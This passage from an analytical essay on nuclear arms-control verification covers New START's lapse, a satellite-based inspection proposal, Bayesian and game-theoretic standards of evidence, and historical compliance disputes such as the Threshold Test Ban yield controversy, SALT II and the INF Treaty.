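Since neither side now supplies data, each must judge the other's restraint by national technical means (NTM) alone. Russia's promise is conditional, so overestimating American warheads could lead it to abandon restraint even if the United States had added none. Both countries could add warheads quickly. Morić and Korda estimate that each could load hundreds more onto its existing missiles.

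According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, the United States sent detailed proposals to Russia and China early in 2026, but in May President Donald Trump rejected a reporter's suggestion that his plan amounted to extending New START with China added. The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* reports that the two countries called Washington irresponsible that month for not working on a replacement for New START. In June the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw signals from Washington but no dialogue on strategic stability was under way (Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026)). There were still no talks in August.

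On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, China, the first time the three countries' leaders had all met for talks. They issued a short declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its fourth and last point reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It sets no weapons limits, no date for the dialogue and no means of verification, and it does not mention New START.

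Before the meeting, Fox News asked Trump whether he would seek inspections in all three countries. Fakti.bg's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China* reports his answer as a yes, but Kommersant's *Трамп допустил проведение ядерных инспекций в России, Китае и США* (2026) quotes a much vaguer reply, in which he spoke of his good relations with Russia and China and said he could not reveal what the three were doing. The day after the meeting, Ryabkov called the declaration a possible starting point but saw no grounds to expect formal nuclear talks soon, either with Washington alone or with China included (Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*).

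China has its own reason for reluctance, because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the other two at more than 5,000 each. Equal limits would either let China build many more warheads or require enormous cuts from the United States and Russia.

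### Could arranged satellite views replace inspectors?

In November 2025, three months before New START expired, Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed "cooperative technical means" as an alternative to regular inspections, which they assumed Russia would not accept again soon. Each side would show its weapons to the other's satellites on request. The two governments would first recommit to New START's limits and resume exchanging data and notifications, either under a treaty or through an informal political arrangement.

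To check a silo, the inspecting state would name it and give a time window when one of its satellites would pass over. The host would open the silo door during the window, and analysts would compare the image with what the host had declared. The host would open the hatches of a submarine in port in the same way. To check warheads, a crew would remove the cover from the front of a missile and leave the reentry vehicles in the open until the satellite had passed. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry large painted codes that a satellite could read. A mobile launcher that could not carry a code would have a simpler marking assigned to its base, and the crew could cover or remove the marking when the launcher left on patrol.

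Satellite monitoring could confirm the number of launchers quite well, since satellites can already see most of them. Confirming that a silo is loaded would depend on the camera's resolution. Morić and Korda show a commercial image of a submarine with open hatches, at a resolution of 30 centimetres, in which five bumps could be either missile canisters or watertight seals. American government satellites take sharper images. Independent analysts worked out from a classified picture that Trump posted online in 2019 that at least one could resolve 10 centimetres. Morić and Korda think that resolution would probably be enough, in good weather, to confirm that a silo is loaded.

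A host might still put an inflatable dummy in an empty silo, or cover a missile to make a loaded silo look empty. Suggested remedies include lighting the silo, painting the missile in a distinctive colour and placing radar reflectors in empty silos. These would help an honest host prove its declaration but would do less to expose a dishonest one, which could put a reflector on top of the cover.

Satellites could count reentry vehicles but could not tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy. This is the smaller problem, because New START's limit on missile warheads already counted reentry vehicles. The bigger problem is the time between the request to open a missile and the satellite's pass. The host has to know in advance which missile to open, and a satellite would see it only briefly, whereas New START's inspectors could keep the front section of a missile in sight while the crew moved it. Morić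 and Korda reply that the notice would be too short for a crew to remove extra warheads. Such short notice may be difficult to arrange, because the crew needs time to take off the cover, and the warheads are within reach once it is off. Several satellites passing in quick succession would help.

Such checks are cheap and hardly disturb a base, so there could be many more of them. In the earlier example of 300 missiles, 15 of them overloaded, ten inspections a year had a 41 percent chance of finding at least one. Forty satellite checks would have about an 89 percent chance, provided that the host could not tamper with a missile before it was checked. They would also produce evidence that a government could publish. If the image came from a commercial satellite, publishing it would not reveal what the accuser's own satellites can do.

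Undeclared missiles would remain as hard to detect as before. Morić and Korda suggest using radar satellites to watch for unusual traffic around storage sites, which might reveal that something had moved but not what it was. Painted codes also provide less information than the old serial numbers, because a code on a vehicle identifies the launcher and not the missile inside it.

Morić and Korda claim that their measures could provide the same transparency as New START, but elsewhere they claim that the chance of detecting a violation would at first be lower. The second claim is more convincing. They also mention a simpler option, a counting rule for warheads like the one in START I.

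The proposal also depends on more Russian cooperation than its title suggests. Russia stopped sending routine notifications in 2023, and it would have to resume them and then open its silos on request. But unlike a visit, an arranged view would let Russia decide exactly what to expose and for how long, and no foreigner would enter the base.

### China's new silos

China has never exchanged data of this kind with the United States, so its silos show what NTM can detect without even an old declaration as a starting point. In 2021, several teams of private analysts using satellite images reported hundreds of new ICBM silos in northern China within about two months. They could count the silos without inspectors because digging just one the size of an American Minuteman's produces roughly 1,100 cubic metres of earth, and the sites had features they recognised from silo sites in other countries.

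Analysts can only estimate how many of the silos hold missiles. Morić and Korda reproduce an image of a silo at Jilantai, a Chinese training area, with vehicles around it that could have been there for maintenance or loading. Even a clear picture of a missile going into one silo would not show what was in the others.

Analysts could try to estimate the number of loaded silos from the loadings they happen to see. Suppose satellites detect one loading in four, and analysts have seen 20. Their best estimate is 80 loaded silos, with a plausible range of about 50 to 110 from chance alone. But if the satellites detect only one in eight, the best estimate is 160. American analysts could once have tested an assumed detection rate for Russia against declarations and notifications, but they have nothing similar for China.

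The uncertainty may also benefit China. An enemy planning a first strike would have to target every silo that might hold a missile, so an empty silo with its door closed would still divert warheads from the loaded ones.

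## How much evidence is enough to call a violation?

Satellites and inspectors always leave some doubt, so a government must decide how much doubt it can accept. Before signing an agreement, it asks whether it could detect the kinds of cheating that matter, and once the agreement is in force, whether particular evidence justifies an accusation.

### Adequate and effective verification

In the 1970s American officials asked whether verification was "adequate". The Mershon Center paper on SALT II defined adequate verification as a chance of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation. Officials did not need to detect every small breach, because the aim was to protect the treaty's benefits, not to win legal arguments. The paper also argued that a government could act on evidence well short of proof, starting by asking the other side for an explanation. Whether the answer was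 frank or evasive would itself be informative.

The Reagan administration changed the standard for verification from "adequate" to "effective". Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper, describes this as a stricter test that emphasised on-site inspection. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, gave the best-known definition during the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes it. Verification was effective if the United States could detect when the other side breached the treaty "in any militarily significant way", in time to respond and deny it the benefit.

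The two definitions are almost the same on paper, since both concern significant breaches and timely discovery, but officials applying them tolerated different amounts of uncertainty. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought seismic measurements accurate to within a factor of two were good enough to verify a limit on nuclear tests, while the Reagan administration did not.

A breach is militarily significant if it is large enough to change the military balance before the other side can respond. Nitze's test therefore depends on how fast each side can build. Suppose 200 hidden missiles would change the balance, the cheating state can build 50 a year, and its rival needs three years to respond. The rival then has to discover the programme within a year, by which time the cheating state could have built 50 missiles. If the rival could respond in one year, it would have three years to discover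 the programme, by which time there could be 150.

Nitze told senators that under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union could keep a militarily significant secret force only at great cost and risk, according to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a news report in the CIA's files. Such a force would also become less reliable over time because the Soviet Union could not flight-test it. Nitze did not claim that the treaty would expose every hidden missile, and William Colby, a former CIA director, conceded that Moscow could hide "several weapons" but not "an effective military force", the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. The SS-23s that came to light in Eastern Europe two years later probably numbered 72, more than the "several" Colby had conceded.

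In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added to Nitze's test the requirement that verification also detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. This closes a gap, because a state could commit many small breaches without any one being significant. It also makes the test much harder to pass, since small breaches are the hardest to detect.

### Law, confidence and military significance

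Officials who agree on the facts may still be answering different questions. A lawyer asks whether the conduct breaks an obligation, an intelligence analyst asks how likely it is that the conduct occurred, and a military planner asks whether it matters.

The State Department's *2020 Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* reserves the word "violation" for conduct that the United States has determined to be inconsistent with a legal obligation. If a factual or legal question is still open, the report uses "compliance concern". A state that breaks a political commitment is "not adhering" to it.

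The Krasnoyarsk radar was a clear legal breach, but its military importance was disputed. Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on arms control for the State Department and then the Senate, thought it was militarily insignificant because it would not have helped shoot down American missiles. Dewey listed it among the most serious militarily significant violations. Timing partly explains the disagreement. In 1987 the radar was still under construction and might have become part of a larger defence, but by 1993 there was a plan to turn it into a furniture factory.

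Recent American claims about Russian nuclear tests raise the opposite problem, because the facts are uncertain. In 2020 the State Department assessed that Russia had carried out weapons experiments that released some nuclear energy, but it did not know how many self-sustaining nuclear experiments, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019 (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2025). The department judged Russia's testing moratorium by the American "zero-yield" standard, under which even a tiny nuclear yield counts as a breach.

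The Defense Intelligence Agency's earlier version of the charge, made in June 2019, was harder to assess. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (2019) criticized the statement for not making clear whether other agencies agreed or how confident the analysts were. In intelligence work, confidence is different from probability. An analyst might think a breach is 70 percent likely based on one informant's word but have low confidence in that figure, because a second informant could easily change it.

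### How far a sign should shift an opinion

A sign of activity at a base supports an accusation only if it is more likely when the state is cheating than when it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability using new evidence, can be used to calculate how much the sign raises the probability of cheating.

Suppose analysts start with a 30 percent suspicion that a missile base is operational, and a 70 percent belief that crews only train there. They then see troops, new barracks and vehicle tracks. They would expect to see these signs 90 percent of the time at an operational base and 60 percent of the time at a training base. The revised probability that the base is operational is

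(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39 percent.

All these numbers are invented, but they show why many of the observations at Plesetsk did little to settle whether the base was operational. The signs were very likely if it was operational but also quite likely if it was not, so they raised the probability that it was operational by only nine percentage points.

The rule is simpler to apply with odds. A 30 percent probability is odds of 3 to 7. The signs are 1.5 times as likely at an operational base as at a training base (0.9/0.6), so the odds rise to 4.5 to 7. To get from 30 percent to 75 percent, which is odds of 3 to 1, the analysts would need evidence seven times as likely at an operational base. A picture of crews loading warheads might be strong enough, but another picture of barracks would not.

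Several weak signs can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Five independent signs, each 1.5 times as likely if the site is an operational base, have a combined likelihood ratio of about 7.6. That would raise the analysts' probability that the site is an operational base from 30 to 76 percent. But barracks, buses and marching soldiers are not independent, because they all appear wherever the army stations a large unit. After the first sign, the others add very little evidence.

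The starting figure matters too. An official who began with a 10 percent suspicion would reach only 14 percent after the original signs, while one who began at 50 percent would reach 60 percent. If "probable" means more likely than not, only the second official would call the base a probable violation, even though both had read the evidence correctly. This is a reason to ask where the starting figure came from. It can reasonably rest on a record of earlier cheating, but not on general hostility towards the other government.

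### When seeing nothing is informative

Not seeing launchers is also evidence if analysts would probably have seen any that were there. In this example, analysts again start with a 30 percent suspicion that a base is operational and has launchers, rather than a training base with none. On open ground, a year of satellite passes might have a 95 percent chance of catching a launcher at an operational base. If analysts see none all year, the probability that the base is operational falls to about 2 percent.

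Now suppose that trees, cloud and camouflage reduce the chance of spotting a launcher to 10 percent. A year without a sighting then lowers the probability only from 30 to 28 percent.

More passes help if each offers a fresh chance to see the launchers, for instance because the cloud has moved. But if there is a 50 percent chance that the crews never bring their launchers into the open by day, even a thousand blank pictures cannot reduce the probability of a violation below about 18 percent. The analysts would then need a different kind of evidence, such as an intercepted order.

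Concealment can itself be a sign of cheating if a state hides more when it has something illegal to hide. But if the state routinely covers legal equipment too, its camouflage is uninformative. A treaty can make concealment somewhat more informative by banning it, because a state that complies with the limits then has a reason to leave its equipment in view.

### What makes cheating a bad bet

Verification can also prevent violations, and for that the evidence only has to be good enough to make cheating unattractive. Game theorists study this problem as an "inspection game" between an inspector and a state that may cheat.

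In the simplest version, a state gains g if it cheats undetected and loses p if the inspector catches it. If it complies, it gains and loses nothing. Let d be the chance of detection. Cheating is worth (1 − d)g − dp on average, which is negative when

d > g / (g + p).

If the penalty is four times the gain, a detection chance above 20 percent is enough to deter the state. If the gain is four times the penalty, the chance has to exceed 80 percent. These thresholds apply only if the state weighs risks in this way and has a roughly accurate idea of the detection chance.

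It also assumes that the inspector detects the cheating early enough to take away the gain. If detection comes too late, the cheater keeps the gain g and suffers the penalty p afterwards, so deterrence requires the chance of detection d to exceed g/p. When the gain is larger than the penalty, no chance of detection is high enough to deter cheating. This is why Nitze's definition includes detection "in time to respond effectively".

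Critics of the INF Treaty thought the weak point was the penalty for violations. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that since 1961 the Soviet Union had kept the gains from its violations without suffering any significant loss. If the penalty is close to zero, even near-certain detection will not deter violations. But the Soviet Union did eventually face a penalty. The New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes an American warning that there could be no future agreements on strategic weapons or defences unless the Soviet Union corrected the Krasnoyarsk violation. By February 1990, Bush (1990) could report in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance* that the Soviet Union had destroyed other illegally deployed radars, at Gomel. These examples show that a penalty can persuade a state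 to reverse a breach. They are weaker evidence that a penalty deters breaches, since the Soviet Union had already built the radars.

### The cost of false alarms

An inspector can also accuse a state that has done nothing wrong. Let a be the chance that this happens to a compliant state, and suppose that a false accusation costs the state the same penalty p. Compliance is now worth −ap instead of zero, and the condition for deterrence becomes

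d > (g + ap) / (g + p).

False alarms make cheating harder to deter, because a state that may be punished even when it complies has less reason to comply. If the penalty is four times the gain from cheating, the chance of detection needed to deter it is 20 percent with no false alarms, 28 percent with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and 60 percent with a rate of 50 percent.

False alarms also make true alarms less believable. Suppose one state in ten is cheating, and the inspector accuses 80 percent of cheaters and 20 percent of compliant states. Among 100 states, the inspector would accuse eight correctly and 18 falsely, so only about 31 percent of accusations would be right.

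*Inspection Games* (2002), a survey of these models by Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, treats a false alarm as harmful to both sides. For any false-alarm rate the inspector is willing to accept, the best test is the one most likely to detect a violation. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, this test raises the alarm when the ratio of the evidence's likelihood under cheating to its likelihood under compliance is high enough. The Bayesian example uses the same ratio. The survey also shows why an inspector may gain by committing to a plan of checks in advance. Otherwise, an inspector who expects compliance is tempted to save effort, and the other side may exploit this.

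The Federation of American Scientists (2000) describes a false alarm from 1997, when the CIA played a large part in an allegation that Russia had set off a small nuclear test on 16 August. Russia was carrying out what it called subcritical experiments, which involve no self-sustaining nuclear reaction. The United States also conducted them. These experiments took place underground and used much of the same equipment as nuclear tests, so preparations at the test site would have looked similar in either case and were poor evidence of a nuclear test.

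### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

The longest-running false alarm of this kind probably concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974. The treaty barred underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, from 31 March 1976. Neither country ratified it until 1990, but both said they would observe the limit. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

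Seismic stations all over the world could detect an explosion of this size, but measuring it was harder. The method is described by van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*. American analysts first measured the P wave, a fast seismic wave that travels through the Earth much as sound travels through air. Its amplitude gave them a magnitude, M, which they converted into a yield in kilotons, q, with the formula

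M = A + B log q + bias correction.

The constants A and B came from explosions of known yield in Nevada and the Sahara. The bias correction allowed for the geology of the test site. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the P wave. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so an explosion there produced a larger signal than an equal one in Nevada. The United States had known about such differences since the mid-1960s. When it exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

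Soon after the limit took effect, the Air Force centre that monitored nuclear tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed a bias correction. But the panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests, so it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested.

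Correcting only half of a bias in seismic magnitude can leave a large error in the estimated yield, because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. Suppose the geology makes a test look 2.5 times as large as it is. Removing half of the magnitude bias still leaves the estimate too high by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6, so a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of 237.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported that congressional sources claimed an explosion on 14 September 1980 had reached about 700 kilotons. Satellite pictures showed Soviet measurement vans twice as far away as usual and unusually large cracks and subsidence in the ground. These signs suggest a bigger explosion than usual, but ground damage also depends on the depth of the device and the rock around it. Seismologists who calibrated the site with surface waves later found that the seven largest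 Soviet tests there from 1976 to 1982 had almost identical yields, close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if Soviet designers were testing right up to the 150-kiloton limit.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration found that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The Reagan Library's fact sheet acknowledges that the evidence was ambiguous and that the government could not reach a definitive conclusion.

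Apart from the geological bias, the measurements had random errors. Officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. For a 150-kiloton explosion, this means 95 percent of estimates fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Even without bias, half of legal tests at exactly 150 kilotons would look like violations. A government can reduce false alarms by accusing only when the estimate is well above the limit, but it will then miss more real breaches. The table shows this trade-off, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

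| Accuse if the estimate exceeds | Chance of accusing after a legal 150-kiloton test | Chance of accusing after an illegal 300-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 97.5% |
| 200 kilotons | 21% | 87% |
| 250 kilotons | 7% | 70% |
| 300 kilotons | 2.5% | 50% |

With a penalty four times the gain, the standard in any row would deter a 300-kiloton test, so a government that chose the last one would prevent the breach and avoid most false alarms. But the false-alarm rate in that row is low only if the allowance for geology is correct. If a legal test looks on average like a 237-kiloton test, the chance of an estimate above 300 kilotons rises from 2.5 to about 25 percent.

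The number of tests also matters. Even if the estimates are unbiased, 20 legal tests at the limit have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one estimate above 300 kilotons. With more tests, analysts can average out random errors but not a bias, which will make each new test seem to confirm the earlier ones. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that "the totality of evidence" had strengthened the finding of a likely violation. If the same correction was wrong for every test, the combined evidence was much weaker than it looked.

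A Defense Department witness warned Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or below, and the same chance of being estimated above 600. A state planning to cheat could not count on errors in its favour. Under the table's assumptions, a 200-kiloton test has about a 21 percent chance of appearing legal, and three such tests have less than a 1 percent chance of all appearing legal.

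The military significance of the supposed breaches was also disputed. The Defense Department argued that tests of 300 to 450 kilotons would be useful now that most Soviet ICBM warheads were in the 500-kiloton range. But both countries had tested much larger weapons in the two years before the limit took effect. In 1987 the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory told senators that the United States normally assumed the Soviet Union had used that time to collect the data it needed.

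### The joint experiment and the revised finding

Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls that the agencies were split three to three by 1987. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a Soviet violation of the limit was likely, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense did. Reagan broke the tie in favour of charging a likely violation. That August, *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that a failure to account for geology had led to incorrect claims of cheating. In 1988 OTA found that all the estimates of Soviet yields fell within the 90 percent range expected if no test had exceeded 150 kilotons.

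The Reagan administration wanted to measure yield with a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed accuracy to within a factor of 1.3. The method depends on knowing the surrounding rock and the exact layout, and an error of one metre in the distance can change the result by about 50 kilotons.

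In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure an explosion at its test site. At the Nevada test, according to a Washington Post report that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons. American officials said the yield was clearly below the 150-kiloton limit, and data from distant Soviet seismic stations indicated 140. The CORRTEX readings were within the method's margin of error, but a government that treated every reading above the limit as a breach would have had to accuse the United States.

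The test in Kazakhstan was more important for the dispute because it gave the United States an independent measure of a Soviet yield, which analysts could compare with the seismic signal to work out the bias. A separate seismic study by Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, used four stations within 750 kilometres of the explosion and estimated a yield of 118 kilotons. Hafemeister writes that the joint experiment vindicated the larger bias correction that the geophysicists Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes had proposed.

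The Bush administration's report of February 1990 no longer accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation, stating instead that "past evidence suggested" that a number of tests had exceeded the limit. Hafemeister describes this as a reversal, but the wording left open whether the tests or the evidence had been at fault. The seismic data cannot rule out a few small breaches either, though the agreed allowance for accidents might have covered those. Boren (1990) notes in *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance* that the two presidents signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990. The Senate approved the treaty that September.

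### Should a government wait for proof?

Dewey complained that analysts were reluctant to call something a violation without categorical proof, which satellites and other remote methods would rarely supply. This is a serious objection to a high standard of proof, because such a standard gives the most protection to the states that are best at hiding. In the Bayesian example, a government that waited for a 75 percent probability of a violation would never accuse a state that hid everything except barracks and vehicle tracks.

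The Threshold Test Ban case shows the danger of a low standard of evidence. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed any further limits on testing exaggerated the uncertainty, and that the agencies judging whether a test ban could be verified did not want one. Hafemeister also thinks the 1987 finding was political, meant to relieve pressure on Washington to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete ban. These critics had commitments of their own. Paine, for example, worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union and sued for the release of the test data. The error also began before Reagan took office. The scientific panel chose the low correction in 1977 out of caution, under a president who wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Politics explains the original error less well than it explains why the charge lasted so long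 after other scientists had challenged it.

A single standard of proof cannot meet both objections, because some responses do far more harm than others if the suspicion is wrong. Let c be the harm from acting against a compliant state and b the harm from failing to act against a cheating one. Acting makes sense when the probability of a breach exceeds c/(b + c). A confidential question does little harm, so b might be nine times c, and a 10 percent probability would be enough to justify asking it. For a public accusation that could wreck an agreement, c might be three times b, and the threshold would be 75 percent. The analysts in the Bayesian example put the probability at 39 percent, so they should ask about the base but not yet accuse anyone.

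This approach works only if officials estimate the probability before they consider the consequences. When a congressman asked Burns to explain the finding of a likely violation, he replied that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt: "That is why we say that it is likely". But an instrument is just as inaccurate when the other side complies as when it cheats, so its inaccuracy is not evidence of a breach. In 1987, Congress would have learned more from the three-to-three split than from the word "likely".

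## What do governments do when a suspicion cannot be settled?

In *After Detection* (1961), Fred Iklé, who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked what a government would do after catching another state breaking an arms-control agreement. He argued that a state thinking of cheating worries less about detection than about what the other side will do next. If the other side has no good response or lacks the will to use one, even excellent monitoring will not deter a breach.

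Iklé's question is harder to answer when the government only suspects a breach. The table lists the main choices, roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Response | What it may achieve | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask privately | An explanation, or a quiet end to the activity | The other side gains time |
| Clarify the text | A rule that both sides read the same way | The new rule may permit what caused the complaint |
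| Demand access | Direct evidence | The other side refuses, or demands the same access in return |
| Publish the charge | Pressure from allies and the public | The evidence exposes a source, or the accused state digs in |
| Hedge militarily | Protection if the suspicion is right | Wasted money if it is wrong |
| Retaliate in kind | An end to the cheater's advantage | The accuser breaks the limit too |
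| Leave the agreement | Freedom to build | Both sides lose the limits and any monitoring rights |

### Private complaints in Geneva

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in December 1972 to deal with problems under the SALT I agreements. Each country sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year. The delegations spent most of their time on practical matters, such as procedures for dismantling old launchers. They could also raise questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a commissioner could ask about an activity without calling it a violation.

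Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, described this work to senators at a closed hearing, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The SCC's rules required private proceedings. Buchheim said that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in those proceedings, including the word "cheating", but would not take well to it "out in the street".

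The United States raised eight complaints under SALT I. One concerned silos of a new design that American intelligence found under construction at Soviet launch sites in 1973. SALT I barred both sides from starting to build new ICBM launchers, so the silos would have violated it if they were meant for missiles. Soviet officials said the silos were hardened launch-control posts. The United States kept collecting intelligence while the two sides talked, and it closed the matter in early 1977 because it had concluded that the Soviet explanation was correct.

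Graybeal thought the most important complaint was about the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence missile. The ABM Treaty barred both sides from testing air-defence radars "in an ABM mode", to keep them from turning defences against aircraft into defences against missiles. In 1973 and 1974 American analysts saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles as they came down at a test range. The Soviet Union might have been upgrading the SA-5, or it might only have been using the radar to measure its own missile tests. The United States had declared in 1972 that it would not object to such measurements, and the Soviet side cited this in its defence. The tracking stopped soon after the United States complained.

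The United States never established what the radar had been doing, but the question mattered much less once the tracking stopped. The Soviet Union could stop without admitting anything, and if it had only been using the radar to measure missile tests, it gave up little by doing so.

Another complaint led to a change in the rules. SALT I barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators had not agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States announced its own definition, which the Soviet Union rejected. The Soviet Union then ignored that definition when it deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced. After discussing the problem in the SCC, the two sides moved it to the SALT II talks, where they agreed on a dividing line based on launch-weight and throw-weight. The SS-19 counted as a light missile under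 the new rule, so the Soviet Union kept it.

The Soviet Union also complained about American shelters over Minuteman silos. From 1973, American crews put up prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet during modernisation work, which the Soviet Union called deliberate concealment. The United States replied that the shelters only kept out the weather, but in 1977 it cut their size by almost half. The Soviet Union was still not satisfied, and the United States stopped using them in May 1979. Much as the Soviet Union had with the radar, the United States changed its behaviour while insisting that it had done nothing wrong.

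Privacy made such retreats easier but gave the public little reason to believe in them. Graybeal knew of only one clear Soviet violation, a missed four-month deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers. The Soviet Union had admitted the delay before the United States could complain, and had agreed to hold back new submarines from sea trials until the work was done. A newspaper column cited the episode as proof that the State Department accepted Soviet excuses uncritically. Senator Edmund Muskie observed that people were more likely to believe a specific charge that nobody answered than a general assurance that all was well.

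Senator John Glenn feared that an administration that had worked so hard to win support for SALT II would conceal any early violation. Graybeal replied that an unanswered suspicion would grow and destroy the agreement, so the agreement's supporters had the most reason to raise one quickly. Events under SALT I partly support both views. The Ford administration did challenge Soviet compliance with agreements that its own party had negotiated, but it waited until early 1975 to raise the issue of silos that American intelligence had found in 1973.

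### Public charges and the end of SALT II

The Reagan administration kept using the SCC, but from January 1984 it also published its charges. In 1985 Congress required an annual report, in secret and public versions. According to a White House directive that December, the United States had raised every issue with Moscow except two "sensitive" ones. The public version left out anything that American officials had not yet raised with the Soviet Union.

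Publication helped to build support at home. In February 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 for a resolution that called Soviet violations an important obstacle to new agreements. Publication had less visible effect on Soviet forces, and Reagan reported a month later that Moscow had corrected none of its violations of SALT II. Buchheim might have blamed the publicity, but the disputes had also become harder to resolve. Switching off a radar during tests is easy, whereas giving up the SS-25 would have meant scrapping a new missile after years of work. Private talks could still produce results on smaller matters. In June 1985 the two sides signed an understanding about operating air-defence and anti-missile equipment at the same time, a problem closely related to the SA-5 complaint.

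That same month Reagan offered to go on observing SALT II while he gave the Soviet Union more time to correct its violations, reverse its military build-up and negotiate seriously. He also told the Defense Department to study ways of strengthening American forces in case the violations continued. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base decisions about its forces on the SALT limits. It stayed within them until 28 November, when it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped with long-range cruise missiles.

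At a special SCC session in July 1986, which the Soviet Union had requested, American officials still promised not to deploy more missile launchers and bombers, or more ballistic-missile warheads, than the Soviet Union did, as long as the threat did not change significantly. They invited the Soviet Union to join them in informal mutual restraint, but it refused.

Reagan gave a "continuing pattern" of Soviet noncompliance as the main reason for his decision. His list included four firm violations of SALT II: the SS-25 missile, the encryption of telemetry, the concealment of the link between missiles and their launchers during tests, and more launchers and bombers than the treaty allowed. By his reasoning, these justified the decision even without the weaker charges about the SS-16 and the Backfire bomber.

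The weaker charges made the pattern look broader, and calling it a "pattern" obscured the differences between them. In December 1985 the administration had also included the "likely" breach of the nuclear-testing limit, a finding that later measurements undermined. Even a firm charge could depend on a debatable reading. The White House found that the Soviet Union had too many launchers and bombers. Its count may have been accurate, but it had inferred the cap of 2,504 from a Soviet political promise to respect SALT II, using the number that the Soviet Union had when the treaty was signed.

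Leaving SALT II was also relatively easy because its limits were due to lapse at the end of 1985. Reagan's decision therefore shows how a government can use uncertain findings to support a case that already has firmer grounds, but it is poor evidence that those findings alone would have been enough.

### Two kinds of test and one missile

The INF Treaty dispute was about a single missile. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but not cruise missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. States could launch those from a fixed test launcher on land, provided they did not intend to base them on the ground. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) reports the American claim that Russia took advantage of this exception.

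*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018, describes how Russia tested the 9M729 missile. Russia first launched it from a fixed launcher and flew it well over 500 kilometres, then launched the same missile from a mobile launcher and flew it less than 500 kilometres. Either flight could have been legal by itself, so Coats combined the two to show a violation. *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase As U.S. Reveals Details*, in Johnson's Russia List, describes the mobile test as within the banned range. That conflicts with Coats's account, because such a test would have been a breach by itself.

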